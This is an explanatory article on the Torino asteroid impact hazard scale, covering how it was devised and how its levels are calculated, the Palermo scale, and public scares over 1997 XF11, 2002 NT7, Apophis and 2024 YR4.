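# The Torino scale as a model for communicating global catastrophic risk

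## How the scale was made and how it assigns a level

The Torino scale is a public scale for the hazard from near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. It combines the chance that an object will hit Earth on a given date and the energy the collision would release into a whole number from 0 to 10, with a colour. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the scale, and astronomers adopted it in 1999 at a workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian). Level 0 means the public has nothing to worry about, and level 10 means a collision is certain and would be a catastrophe for the whole planet. No object has rated above 4. People who study other global catastrophic risks (risks of severe harm to humanity worldwide), including those from AI, have since used the scale as a model.

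### Why an impact probability rises before it falls

When an astronomer finds a new asteroid, many slightly different orbits fit the few measured positions, each of which has a small error. Describing an orbit takes six numbers, so the possible orbits fill a volume in six-dimensional space, as D'Abramo (2010) explains in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*. Some of those orbits may end in a collision decades ahead. Computer systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California and at the University of Pisa sample the volume and estimate the probability that the true orbit is one of these. This impact probability reflects astronomers' uncertainty about the orbit, since the asteroid will either hit or miss.

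Because an object's orbit is uncertain, its possible positions on the date of the potential impact form a region that is usually very long and thin. In an interview reported by Smithsonian magazine, Binzel compared this region to a strand of fettuccine with Earth lying underneath. The probability of impact is the fraction of the strand that overlaps Earth.

Suppose the strand is a million kilometres long, every position along it is equally likely, and Earth, about 13,000 kilometres across, lies somewhere under it. The probability of impact is 1.3%. A few more nights of observation halve the strand's length. If Earth is still under the remaining half, the probability doubles to 2.6%, though the asteroid's path has not changed. Halving the strand again raises it to 5.2%. Then another night's data rules out the part over Earth, and the probability drops to zero. Real strands are densest in the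 middle and thin out towards the ends, so the fall usually takes a few steps. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the probability can't reach zero until Earth falls outside the range of possible positions.

New data usually raises the impact probability. Suppose each night's data trims a tenth off the strand. Nine times in ten, Earth is still covered and the probability goes up by a ninth. One time in ten, Earth drops out and the probability collapses. If the original figure was fair, the rises and the collapse cancel out on average, but small rises are common and the collapse happens only once. Many objects that will miss should therefore produce a run of rising numbers. An object that will hit also produces rising numbers, all the way to 1, and in the early weeks nobody can tell the two apart. Morrison, Harris and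 colleagues (2003), in *Dealing with the Impact Hazard*, expected many more threats to vanish suddenly than to keep growing.

### The scare of March 1998

The case that made astronomers take public communication seriously did not fit this pattern. Chapman (1999), one of the astronomers reporters were telephoning at the time, describes it in detail in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*.

Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid positions for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). On 11 March 1998 he published a circular about 1997 XF11, an asteroid one or two kilometres across discovered the previous December. He predicted that it would pass about 46,000 kilometres from Earth on 26 October 2028. In a note for the press, he called the chance of a collision small but "not entirely out of the question". He gave no probability, so colleagues used his predicted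 miss distance and margin of error to calculate one of at least 0.1%. An asteroid that size could threaten civilisation, and the story led the news around the world.

The figure was wrong. At JPL, Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas found that the region of possible positions was more than a thousand times longer than it was wide and missed Earth entirely. That same evening, they calculated that the probability of impact was effectively zero. Marsden would not withdraw his announcement, and the story ran for another day, until Eleanor Helin, also of JPL, found the asteroid on films from 1990. Those positions gave a miss distance of nearly a million kilometres, and the New York Post ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

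The observations already in hand were enough to rule out a collision in 2028, had anyone with the right software used them. Chapman therefore calls it a myth that old photographs were needed, as many journalists concluded. Marsden's defence was that more data is always the remedy for an uncertain orbit. He had a small point, because later work found that, on the March data, the asteroid had about one chance in 100,000 of passing in 2028 through one of a few narrow "keyholes" in space, from which Earth's gravity would steer it into a collision years afterwards. The 1990 films removed that chance, but it hardly justified a scare about 2028.

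By then Binzel already had a hazard index that ran from 0 to 5, and he rated XF11 at 3.5, higher than he had ever imagined seeing. The rating was wrong because the 0.1% impact probability used to calculate it was wrong. Chapman took this as a warning that a level on the new scale would also be only as reliable as the probability used to assign it, so somebody has to check the calculation before anyone announces a level.

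### From hazard index to Torino scale

According to *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005), Binzel described his idea for a numerical rating to the astronomer Carl Sagan over dinner in Boston in 1992, and Sagan promptly offered the support of the Planetary Society, the space advocacy group he had co-founded. Binzel presented the index at a United Nations conference in 1995. He told Salon in 2025 that it got a lot of discussion but not much enthusiasm. He wanted the index because astronomers were beginning to find objects with a tiny but nonzero chance of impact, and each astronomer described such a chance in different words. Keeping quiet until an impact was ruled out would not have worked, because the observations were public and anyone with the skill could compute the orbit.

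The objections Chapman records were practical. One question was whether the values should be whole numbers or decimals. Some colleagues wanted the scale to register a predicted impact only if it was likelier than the background hazard, the average rate at which objects of a given energy or more hit Earth. Others feared that a rating that changed from week to week would confuse people, but Chapman replies that hurricane ratings change in the same way. Binzel consulted colleagues and science journalists and came back with a scale of eleven whole numbers, limited to impacts in the next hundred years.

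Binzel brought the scale to an international workshop on impacts in Turin in the first week of June 1999. There Andrea Milani, of the University of Pisa, tested the participants with a slide covered by an opaque sheet. He said it described an asteroid with a non-zero chance of hitting Earth on a particular date in the next century, and asked whether he should show it or send it for review first. The group drafted guidelines during the week, and on the last day Milani applied them and uncovered the slide. The object, 1998 OX4, was a couple of hundred metres wide and had less than one chance in a million of hitting Earth, which rates a 0 on Binzel's scale and doesn't merit news coverage.

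The workshop voted for the scale and named it after the city. *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters* (MIT News, 22 July 1999) reported that the IAU would announce its endorsement that day at a United Nations conference on outer space in Vienna. Binzel published the formal account as *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000).

### The inputs, the colours and the rules

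An object's level depends on the impact probability, *p*, a number between 0 and 1, and the impact energy, *E*, measured in megatons. A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT. If an object could hit on several dates, each date gets its own level, and the highest can be used as the level for the object.

Both inputs are uncertain. *E* is kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the speed. Astronomers can calculate the speed precisely from the orbit, but they usually have to estimate the mass from the object's brightness, by assuming how much light its surface reflects and how dense it is. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) judged that most masses estimated this way are right to within a factor of about two. They thought a computed *p* could be off by a factor of ten or more, but was generally off by much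 less.

The scale groups its levels into five colours. The table below uses the 1999 headings, as printed in TerraDaily's *Asteroid Danger Scale Developed* (1999). Astronomers changed the wording in 2005 but not the calculation. In the last column, *X* stands for *E* × *p*^(3/2).

| Level | Colour and 1999 heading | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White: "Events Having No Likely Consequences" | *E* < 1, or *X* < 0.0001 |
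| 1 | Green: "Events Meriting Careful Monitoring" | *E* ≥ 1, *p* < 0.01, 0.0001 ≤ *X* < 0.1 |
| 2 | Yellow: "Events Meriting Concern" | *p* < 0.01, 0.1 ≤ *X* < 100 |
| 3 | Yellow | 0.01 ≤ *p* < 0.99, 1 ≤ *E* < 100 |
| 4 | Yellow | 0.01 ≤ *p* < 0.99, *E* ≥ 100, *X* < 100 |
| 5 | Orange: "Threatening Events" | *p* < 0.99, *E* < 100,000, *X* ≥ 100 |
| 6 | Orange | *p* < 0.01, *X* ≥ 100 |
| 7 | Orange | 0.01 ≤ *p* < 0.99, *E* ≥ 100,000 |
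| 8 | Red: "Certain Collisions" | *p* ≥ 0.99, 1 ≤ *E* < 100 |
| 9 | Red | *p* ≥ 0.99, 100 ≤ *E* < 100,000 |
| 10 | Red | *p* ≥ 0.99, *E* ≥ 100,000 |

Impacts below the cut at 1 megaton do no serious damage on the ground. Above it, the cuts at 100 and 100,000 megatons separate impacts that would cause local, regional and global destruction. The scale treats a collision as certain from *p* = 0.99 upward.

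Because of these cuts, no object can pass through all eleven levels. As its impact probability rises from nearly nothing to certainty, an object of 1 to 100 megatons goes through levels 0, 1, 3 and 8. One between 100 and 100,000 megatons goes through 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and anything larger goes through 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 10. *2024 YR4* (Deen and Lam, 2026) notes that the vast majority of tracked objects have never left 0, and that only a handful a year reach 1 before further observations return them to 0.

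A hypothetical 50-megaton object with an impact probability *p* of 0.00001 has an *X* of 50 × 0.00001^(3/2), or about 0.0000016. This is far below 0.0001, so its level is 0. The level rises to 1 when *p* passes roughly 0.00016, or one chance in about 6,300, and is still 1 at *p* = 0.001, where *X* is 0.0016. At *p* = 0.02, the probability is above 1%, so *X* no longer matters for an object this small, and the level is 3. At *p* = 0.995, the level is 8. The object skips level 2 because *X* has to reach 0.1 while *p* is still under 0.01, which takes more than 100 megatons.

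For objects of the same density and speed, energy rises with the cube of the diameter. With the exponent of 3/2, the probability along a line of constant *X* therefore falls with the square of the diameter, so an asteroid ten times as wide needs only a hundredth of the probability to reach the same level. Morrison and colleagues' thresholds for level 1 fit this pattern, with one in a million for an object a kilometre wide and one in ten thousand for an object 100 metres wide.

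Published descriptions of the line between levels 0 and 1 contradict one another. Binzel's 2000 paper describes level 1 as comparable to the yearly chance of an impact by an object of the same size. Chapman puts the line at a tenth of the yearly chance for kilometre-sized asteroids, and the public text of 1999 used the chance over the next few decades. With the background rate that Chesley and colleagues use, 0.03 × *E*^(−4/5) impacts a year, the line is at about a third of the yearly chance for an asteroid a kilometre wide and about a fourteenth for a 1-megaton object. The 1999 description is the furthest from these values.

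Chesley and colleagues also complained that the scale plays down very large impacts and plays up small ones. A 1-megaton object leaves level 0 when its expected energy (*p* times *E*) reaches about 2 kilotons, but a million-megaton object, which could end a civilisation, has to reach about 215 kilotons. They attributed this to the drive for simplicity, since one number has to reflect both how bad an impact would be and how unusual the prediction is.

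### A check against real cases

Chesley and colleagues also listed the predicted impacts of 23 objects and marked 11 of those impacts as level 1. Their text prints the exponent as −3/2, which must be a mistake, because it would give more likely impacts less weight. With +3/2, the results for the 11 marked impacts are as follows.

| Object | Year of possible impact | *E* (megatons) | *p* (chances in a million) | *X* |
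|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 XF11 | 2039 | 240,000 | 0.7 | 0.00014 |
| 1997 XF11 | 2040 | 240,000 | 20 | 0.021 |
| 1997 XF11 | 2041 | 240,000 | 2 | 0.00068 |
| 1997 XF11 | 2043 | 240,000 | 2 | 0.00068 |
| 1997 XF11 | 2048 | 240,000 | 0.6 | 0.00011 |
| 1999 AN10 | 2044 | 95,000 | 6.2 | 0.0015 |
| 2001 VK5 | 2011 | 66,000 | 9.1 | 0.0018 |
| 2001 VK5 | 2014 | 66,000 | 1.5 | 0.00012 |
| 2001 WN5 | 2070 | 13,000 | 67 | 0.0071 |
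| 1994 WR12 | 2074 | 71 | 160 | 0.00014 |
| 2000 SG344 | 2030 | 1.1 | 2,000 | 0.000098 |

Ten of the eleven marked events satisfy the rule. The other, 2000 SG344, falls short by 2%, well within the rounding of the published figures. Every event that Chesley and colleagues left unmarked is either below the line or under 1 megaton. The lower boundary of level 1 is therefore well supported, but the list has no events above level 1 to test the other boundaries.

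Five of the entries are for XF11, based on observations from March 1998, and none of these is for 2028. A careful astronomer using the scale at the time would have given 2028 a 0 and a few later dates a 1.

The closest unmarked case is 2001 VK5 again, for a date in 2024. Its *X* is also 0.000098, but it rated 0 and 2000 SG344 rated 1. Cases like this are why Chesley and colleagues objected to whole numbers, which can put two practically identical events on different levels and two very different ones on the same level.

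### What the scale leaves out

The scale's largest omission is the time until impact. An impact 90 days away and one 90 years away get the same level if *p* and *E* are the same. Binzel's paper therefore recommends reporting the level "inseparably with the date of close encounter", so that the date can convey the urgency. That works as long as journalists repeat both. The scale assigns no level to impacts more than a hundred years ahead. Chesley and colleagues included time in the Palermo scale, a logarithmic measure designed for specialists, but they thought the Torino scale's omissions made it better for a wide audience.

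The cut at 1 megaton is harder to defend on those grounds. It is based on the protection the atmosphere gives. Morrison and colleagues estimate that, except for rare metallic objects, an impact needs an energy of a few megatons for its blast to reach the ground. An object below the cut rates 0 even if astronomers are sure it will hit. In February 2013 an asteroid of about half a megaton exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, broke thousands of windows and injured about 1,500 people. Nobody had predicted it, but even if astronomers had been certain it would hit, they would have had to announce it as level 0. In the text published by NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), the heading for that level has been "No Hazard" since the scale was reworded in 2005.

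## False alarms, the Palermo scale and the rewording of 2005

### A finer scale for specialists

Nearly every predicted impact rates 0 on the Torino scale. This spares the public a stream of unimportant news, but astronomers have limited telescope time and need to know which of the objects rated 0 to observe first. The Torino levels are too coarse for that and ignore the date of the possible impact. Chesley and colleagues therefore proposed a second scale for specialists. They named it after Palermo, the Sicilian city where they had presented it in 2001 and at whose observatory the first asteroid was discovered.

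The Palermo scale compares a predicted impact with the background hazard, *f*, which Chesley and colleagues put at 0.03 × *E*^(−4/5) impacts a year. That makes one impact every 33 years for 1 megaton and one every 2.1 million years for a million megatons. Over the *T* years until the predicted date, the chance of a random impact at least as large is roughly *f* × *T*, as long as the product is small. The Palermo value is

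*P* = log₁₀[*p* / (*f* × *T*)]

A Palermo value of 0 means that the predicted impact is as likely as a random impact of at least the same size before the same date. At −2 it is 1% as likely, and at +2 it is 100 times as likely. NASA's explanation for specialists, *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, describes values below −2 as having no likely consequences, values from −2 to 0 as meriting careful monitoring, and positive values as meriting some concern.

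Chesley and colleagues also derived the ratio from energy. The expected energy of a predicted impact is *p* × *E*. Differentiating *f* gives the rate of random impacts at each energy, 0.024 × *E*^(−9/5) a year per megaton. Multiplying this rate by the energy and integrating from *E*/α to α*E* gives the energy delivered by random impacts in that band, 0.12 × (α^(1/5) − α^(−1/5)) × *E*^(1/5) megatons a year. Dividing the expected energy of the predicted impact by the energy random impacts deliver over *T* years gives *p* / (*f* × *T*) again, except for an extra factor of 4 × (α^(1/5) − α^(−1/5)) in the denominator, which equals 1 when α is about 1.865. So the ratio also compares the energy expected from one object with the energy expected from random impacts of roughly half to twice its energy.

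For the possible impact of 1997 XF11 in 2040, the energy *E* is 240,000 megatons, which makes the background frequency *f* about 0.0000015 a year, or 0.000057 over 38 years. The impact probability was 0.00002, so the ratio is 0.35 and the Palermo value *P* is −0.45. The predicted impact was about a third as likely as a random impact of that size or larger during the same period.

Because the Palermo scale takes the date of a possible impact into account, it can rank two objects in the opposite order from the Torino scale. In early 2002 the asteroid 2001 PM9, about 700 metres wide, had 1.7 chances in a million of hitting Earth in 2005. The much smaller 1994 WR12 had 160 chances in a million of hitting in 2074. PM9 rated 0 on the Torino scale and WR12 rated 1, but their Palermo values were −1.49 and −2.66. The Palermo scale gives very low values to threats in the far future. Eros, one of the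 largest near-Earth objects, has perhaps one chance in a million of hitting Earth about a million years from now. Its expected energy is enormous, at 160 megatons, but its Palermo value is −3.9 because a random impact that large is about 8,000 times more likely over the same period than an impact by Eros.

The Palermo scale also has no lower limit on energy. A half-megaton object certain to hit in a year would rate about +1.3 on the Palermo scale but 0 on the Torino scale.

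### The scare over 2002 NT7

When Chesley and colleagues wrote their paper, no object had received a positive Palermo value. The first to receive one, in July 2002, made headlines.

A telescope in New Mexico detected 2002 NT7, an asteroid about two kilometres wide, on 9 July. Britt (2002) recounts in *NASA Scientists Call British Media's Asteroid Hype Unethical Rubbish* that NASA put the odds of it hitting Earth on 1 February 2019 at six in a million, while European analysts put them at sixteen in a million. Both groups posted their results on websites intended mainly for other scientists. David Morrison of NASA explained in SpaceRef's *NEO News (07/25/02) Confusion on 2002 NT7* (2002) that they made no announcement because new observations would probably settle the matter within days.

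Reporters found the figures anyway. The Independent reported that an asteroid more than a mile wide was heading for Earth, and that it was the first to get a positive rating on the Palermo scale. The BBC described NT7 as the most threatening object yet detected and "on an impact course with Earth". The claim that it was the most threatening came from Benny Peiser, a social anthropologist at Liverpool John Moores University who ran a newsletter on asteroid threats. He was right that NT7 ranked above every earlier object, but all of those had been very unlikely to hit. Don Yeomans of JPL gave six interviews to BBC reporters on the Tuesday night, and most began with the assumption that there would be a collision.

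NT7's record Palermo value peaked at only 0.18, which made an impact about one and a half times as likely as a random one. If a two-kilometre asteroid has an impact energy of a million megatons, the background chance over those sixteen and a half years is about eight in a million. NASA's estimate of NT7's impact probability is slightly below that and the European one is twice as high, so whether the Palermo value was positive or negative could depend on which estimate a reporter used. Both teams rated NT7 at 1 on the Torino scale, according to Sky & Telescope's *No Asteroid Strike in 2019* (2002), and observations had ruled out the impact by 28 July.

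David Whitehouse, who wrote the BBC story, defended it as completely accurate, since the orbit did have an "impact solution" in 2019. He also complained that astronomers used phrases such as "almost no chance", and that journalists could "drive a cart and horses" through the gap between "almost" and "not zero". Morrison (2002), in *NEO News (08/06/02) Last words on NT7*, replied that an object is not on a collision course just because its uncertain orbit allows a tiny chance of impact. He argued that, by Whitehouse's standard, a newspaper could report that engineers warn the Space Shuttle could explode on its next launch. Morrison's argument is stronger, but Whitehouse had identified a real weakness in how astronomers reassured people.

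Chapman and Mulligan (2002) concluded in *NEO Impact Hazard Scales in the Context of Other Hazard Scales* that public use of the Palermo scale had made the scare worse. In a longer account, *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, Mulligan and Chapman likened talk of a "first positive value" to calling a plane crash in 2001 the worst transport disaster of the century. They thought the story might have run on page 17 if everyone involved had explained that new observations would almost certainly bring the probability of impact to zero. They wanted astronomers to copy seismologists, who argue about earthquake scales among themselves and give the public one magnitude.

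They also suggested that astronomers could quietly redefine the Torino level as the Palermo value plus 2.5, rounded to a whole number, with little visible change. This works only roughly. The formula gives 1 for six of the eleven impacts that Chesley and colleagues marked as level 1, and is off by one for the other five. For NT7 it gives 3, which would have put the asteroid under the heading "Events Meriting Concern" in the same week that astronomers were trying to calm people down.

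Keeping to the Torino scale did not prevent scares either. *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* (2005) notes that objects barely above 0 had made big headlines on odds of one in a million. In September 2003 a press release about a possible impact in 2014 set off another scare, which further observations soon ended. According to a report that NASA archived, such episodes happened about once a year. The report quoted Peiser's complaint that astronomers had forgotten the lessons of five years of "PR blunders".

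### Apophis reaches level 4

The asteroid Apophis, then known as 2004 MN4 and thought to be about 400 metres wide, received the highest rating so far. Astronomers at Kitt Peak in Arizona observed it for two nights in June 2004, and an observer in Australia found it again on 18 December. The possible impact date was 13 April 2029. Astronomy's *2004 MN4* reported that new observations kept raising the odds, from 1 in 300 on 23 December to a peak of 1 in 37, or 2.7%. The Palermo values below assume an impact energy of 1,500 megatons.

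| December 2004 | Chance of impact | Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1 in 300 | 2 | +0.2 |
| 24 | 1 in 60 | 4 | +0.9 |
| 25 | 1 in 45 | 4 | +1.0 |
| 27 | 1 in 37 | 4 | +1.1 |

At 1,500 megatons, the background hazard is one impact about every 11,600 years, or one chance in 476 over the 24.3 years to 2029. The predicted impact was therefore about 13 times more likely than a random one, and the base-10 logarithm of 13 is 1.1.

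The Palermo value climbed steadily while the Torino level jumped from 2 to 4. The Space Review's *Revising the Torino Scale* objected that the jump came only from crossing an arbitrary line at 1%. It proposed replacing the single number with a letter for the possible devastation and a digit for the chance of impact, adjusted for how much data there was. That would remove the jump, but the public would have to interpret two quantities, and Mulligan and Chapman had already warned that even educated lay people struggle with two-dimensional scales.

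On 27 December Jeff Larsen and Anne Descour of the Spacewatch Observatory, near Tucson, found faint images of Apophis in archived pictures from 15 March. Binzel (2004) reported for the IAU in *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4* that the three extra months of positions ruled out an impact in 2029. The Torino level for the 2029 encounter fell straight to 0, and no later encounter in the century rated above 1.

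Few people noticed this, because the odds rose over Christmas and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December took over the news. Apophis shows that the rules for assigning levels could be applied to a serious case, but it is little guide to how the public would react to a level 4 on an ordinary news day.

### New words for the same numbers

Two descriptions of level 4 were in use that week. Space.com's *Asteroid With Chance of Hitting Earth in 2029 Now Being Watched* used the 1999 heading, "events meriting concern". Binzel's statement for the IAU used new wording, which he and his colleagues had published in a book chapter that autumn. MIT publicised the new wording in April 2005. It did not change how levels are calculated. The table compares the old and new headings and includes the advice from NASA's current text.

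| Level | 1999 heading | 2005 heading | Advice on public and official response since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Events Having No Likely Consequences | No Hazard | None |
| 1 | Events Meriting Careful Monitoring | Normal | No cause for public attention or concern |
| 2 | Events Meriting Concern | Meriting Attention by Astronomers | No cause for public attention or concern |
| 3, 4 | Events Meriting Concern | Meriting Attention by Astronomers | Attention by public and officials if less than a decade away |
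| 5 | Threatening Events | Threatening | Government planning may be warranted if less than a decade away |
| 6 | Threatening Events | Threatening | The same, if less than three decades away |
| 7 | Threatening Events | Threatening | International planning warranted |
| 8–10 | Certain Collisions | Certain Collisions | None |

Critics had said that the original scale frightened people, which Binzel called "the opposite of what was intended" in MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. He told Rayl that the phrase "careful monitoring" was the main example. Astronomers meant that somebody should keep tracking the object, but the public thought that scientists were worried and were watching to find out whether everyone would die.

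Chapman and Mulligan had made the same point in 2002, when they compared the Torino scale with the US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terrorism alerts and noted that neither told ordinary people what to do. The Red Cross had supplemented the terrorism alerts with separate advice for individuals, families, neighbourhoods, schools and businesses. The 2005 text partly does this by addressing astronomers separately from the public and officials, but it gives no advice at levels 8 to 10, where people would need it most.

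The revision also added the time until a possible impact to the descriptions of the levels, but this time still did not affect the number assigned. Apophis was 24 years from its possible impact, so under the new text even level 4 did not call for public attention. The same odds of an impact nine years away would have. People learn of that distinction only if journalists report the description along with the number.

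*Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) reports that Yeomans also worried about the public seeing NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next. The text for levels 1 to 4 now prepares readers for such reversals by adding that new observations will probably return the object to 0. That was a fair statement for Apophis at 1 in 37, but not for all of level 3, which covers every probability from 1% to 99% for objects of 1 to 100 megatons. A 50-megaton asteroid with a 90% chance of hitting Earth would still be a 3, and the public would read in the official description that it would most likely drop to 0.

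### Objections to the numbers themselves

Peiser thought new wording did not address the problem. In *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* he argued that both scales flag objects before the data are good enough. He considered the central issue in communication to be the reliability of the observations and the urgency of the threat, rather than probability or size.

The impact probability already reflects poor data, which partly answers Peiser's objection. NT7's position in February 2019 was uncertain by many millions of kilometres, which is why its probability was only a few in a million. But the calculation relies on astronomers' estimates of their own errors, which can be wrong. According to Astronomy's *Will Earth break up 2004 MN4?*, later data changed Apophis's predicted miss distance in 2029 by more than the December error estimate allowed. The asteroid would still miss, but Peiser was right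 that the public can't judge from a probability alone how far to trust it.

Brian Marsden, whose announcement had started the 1998 scare, wanted to measure the data directly. His Purgatorio Ratio divides the time astronomers have tracked an object by the time until its first possible impact. He told Adler that anything below 0.01 was "of no conceivable interest", and that the ratio would avoid "the silly business last December", when Apophis's ratings changed from day to day.

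The ratio works well for NT7. Astronomers had tracked it for 15 days when the headlines appeared, and the possible impact was sixteen and a half years away, so the ratio was 0.0025, below Marsden's threshold. It works less well for Apophis. By 27 December the observations spanned 191 days, which gives 0.021. The ratio would have been steady, as Marsden wanted, but at twice his threshold. It also leaves out the impact probability and the energy. An asteroid with an even chance of hitting Earth in ten years would be "of no conceivable interest" until astronomers had tracked it for 37 days.

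Binzel replied that the Palermo scale and the Purgatorio Ratio both need a scientist to interpret them. He called the Torino scale a "decoder ring", because anyone can look up a level and read what it means. This is a good defence of a public scale, but it doesn't address Marsden's complaint that the level doesn't show how little data it may be based on.

D'Abramo went further and proposed a different probability. His *W* is the share of listed asteroids of a given size that eventually hit Earth. An asteroid is listed if the monitoring systems have found at least one possible impact for it. He calculates *W* by dividing the yearly number of impacts in a size range by the yearly number of newly listed asteroids in that range. For simplicity, he assumes that astronomers discover and list every asteroid that is going to hit.

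By D'Abramo's figures, asteroids between 300 and 390 metres wide hit Earth about once in 94,000 years. If astronomers list ten of them a year, about one in 940,000 of those listed will hit. He puts *W* for Apophis below one in a million, whereas the monitoring systems had computed an impact probability of 1 in 38. He concludes that *W* is the "proper" impact probability of a newly discovered object.

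This is a mistake, because *W* depends only on an asteroid's size and the fact that it is listed, not on what astronomers have learned about its orbit. Suppose they list 100,000 asteroids of one size. For 37 of them the impact probability is 1 in 37, and for the rest it is practically zero. One of the 100,000 should hit, so *W* is 1 in 100,000 for all of them, including the 37 that deserve attention. Anyone who dismissed those 37 because *W* is low would be dismissing the one that should hit.

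D'Abramo's other example has the same fault. Astronomers discovered 2008 TC3, an asteroid 2 to 4 metres wide, about 20 hours before it hit Earth. He points out that *W* is practically 1 for objects of that size, but *W* would have been practically 1 for any listed asteroid that small, including one that was going to miss.

Base rates are more useful for checking the computed probabilities as a group. If those probabilities are fair, at least one in 37 of the objects that ever reach an impact probability of 1 in 37 should go on to hit. In December 2004, the chance of a random impact by an object of Apophis's size or larger by 2029 was about 1 in 476. The expected number of such objects reaching 1 in 37 was therefore at most 37/476, or about 0.08, which is the inverse of the Palermo ratio of 13. An alarm like Apophis thus had about a 1 in 13 chance of occurring if the computed probabilities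 were fair, so a single such alarm is only weak evidence that they are too high.

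## The call to replace the scale in 2014 and the test of 2024 YR4

### A scale without probabilities

In 2014 a group of communication specialists, officials and astronomers recommended a public scale that left out probability. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies that issues international notices of possible impacts, had asked for advice on what to tell the public. The Secure World Foundation hosted a two-day workshop that September. IAWN's *Workshop on Communicating about Asteroid Impact Warnings and Mitigation Plans* lists fourteen participants, not including Binzel. Linda Billings, a consultant to NASA's asteroid programme, organised the workshop with Laura Delgado López of the foundation. Other participants came from the European Space Agency (ESA), the Minor Planet Center, the US State Department and the Federal Emergency Management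 Agency (FEMA).

The workshop's report found that scales based on probability were "of limited value" with non-experts. It asked IAWN to consider the Broomfield Hazard Scale, which describes the damage an impact would do but not its likelihood. The journalist Leonard David, who took part in the workshop, lists the other recommendations in his Space.com article *Asteroid Impact Threat*: a five-year plan, a full-time communications officer, briefings for reporters, and a website with a full-time webmaster. José Luis Galache of the Minor Planet Center told him that people see the danger from an asteroid as mostly "all or nothing". Galache wanted them to know whether to expect a light show, a sonic boom, a shock wave or something worse, since an asteroid could cause any of these.

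A scale of effects can help people protect themselves once astronomers know an asteroid will hit. Before the Chelyabinsk meteor, a warning to stay away from windows would have helped people far more than a Torino rating of 0. But most asteroids that cause an alarm miss. A 60-metre asteroid would do the same damage if it hit, whether the chance of that was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 30, so its category on a scale of effects would stay the same throughout the alarm and even after astronomers had ruled out an impact.

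IAWN's steering committee had not reviewed the recommendations when David wrote. At its meeting in October 2016, Gerhard Drolshagen of ESA, another workshop participant, described an attempt to create another scale in the spirit of the Torino, Palermo and Broomfield scales. Billings urged members to avoid discussing impact probabilities with the public and offered a standard template for announcements. According to IAWN's *4th Meeting of the Steering Committee*, members also worried about the legal risk of a badly worded warning, because scientists in Italy had faced criminal charges over their statements about earthquakes.

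Another proposed replacement came from a graduate student working for Detlef Koschny of ESA. IAWN's *Supporting Documents* describes it as a scale that "many think would be more useful" to the public than the Torino and Palermo scales. None of the proposed scales had replaced the Torino scale by January 2025, when IAWN gave an impact probability in its first formal notice outside an exercise.

### Two levels for one asteroid

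A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. CNEOS at JPL and two centres in Italy, ESA's at Frascati and NEODyS, independently calculated its impact probability. All three soon found a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* that their figures were within 20% of one another. Even so, CNEOS rated the asteroid 0 on the Torino scale, while the two European centres rated it 1.

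The formula shows how this could happen. An asteroid 56 metres wide, with a density 2.6 times that of water and an impact speed of 17 kilometres a second, has an energy of about 8 megatons. At that energy, the boundary between levels 0 and 1 is an impact probability of 0.054%, so a centre that computed 0.050% would give a 0 and one that computed 0.058% would give a 1. CNEOS moved to level 1 on 29 December, once it had more observations.

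| Date | Chance of impact (CNEOS) | Torino level | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | 0 or 1 | First calculations |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | 1 | Probability still rising |
| 27 January | Just over 1% | 3 | All three centres pass 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% | 3 | IAWN issues its notice |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | Peak |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 | IAWN and NASA send the all-clear |

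### The jump to level 3

A disagreement at 1% would have mattered much more. For an asteroid of this size, 1% separates level 1 from level 3. At 1%, NASA's policy also calls for notifying other US agencies, and IAWN has to issue a warning. In the week before YR4 passed 1%, CNEOS put the probability of impact at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA's centre at 0.99%.

Specialists from the three centres met on 22 and 23 January to compare how they weighted the observations and which ones they rejected. They accepted that small differences would remain, but agreed that "1% should be crossed at the same time", according to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025). This prevented a period when one agency announced a 1 and another a 3. However, the date of the change then depended partly on this agreement, and nobody could tell that from the level.

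Estimates of the asteroid's size still ranged from 40 to 90 metres, but this uncertainty did not affect its Torino level. Assuming the same density and speed, the impact energy would be roughly 3 to 33 megatons, all within the range of level 3.

On 27 January the possible impact was seven years and eleven months away. Under the description of level 3, an asteroid merits attention by the public and officials if its possible impact is less than ten years away, and this was the first time a real asteroid had met that condition. The possible impact of Apophis had been more than ten years away.

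Officials responded mostly with notices and meetings. NASA informed FEMA and other agencies on 28 January. The next evening IAWN notified the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, which sent a circular to member states on 30 January. IAWN also notified the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies consider how to deflect an asteroid. YR4 met that group's guidelines for starting to plan a mission, but on 5 February the group decided that it was too early. It preferred to wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May, when the impact probability would be based on much more data.

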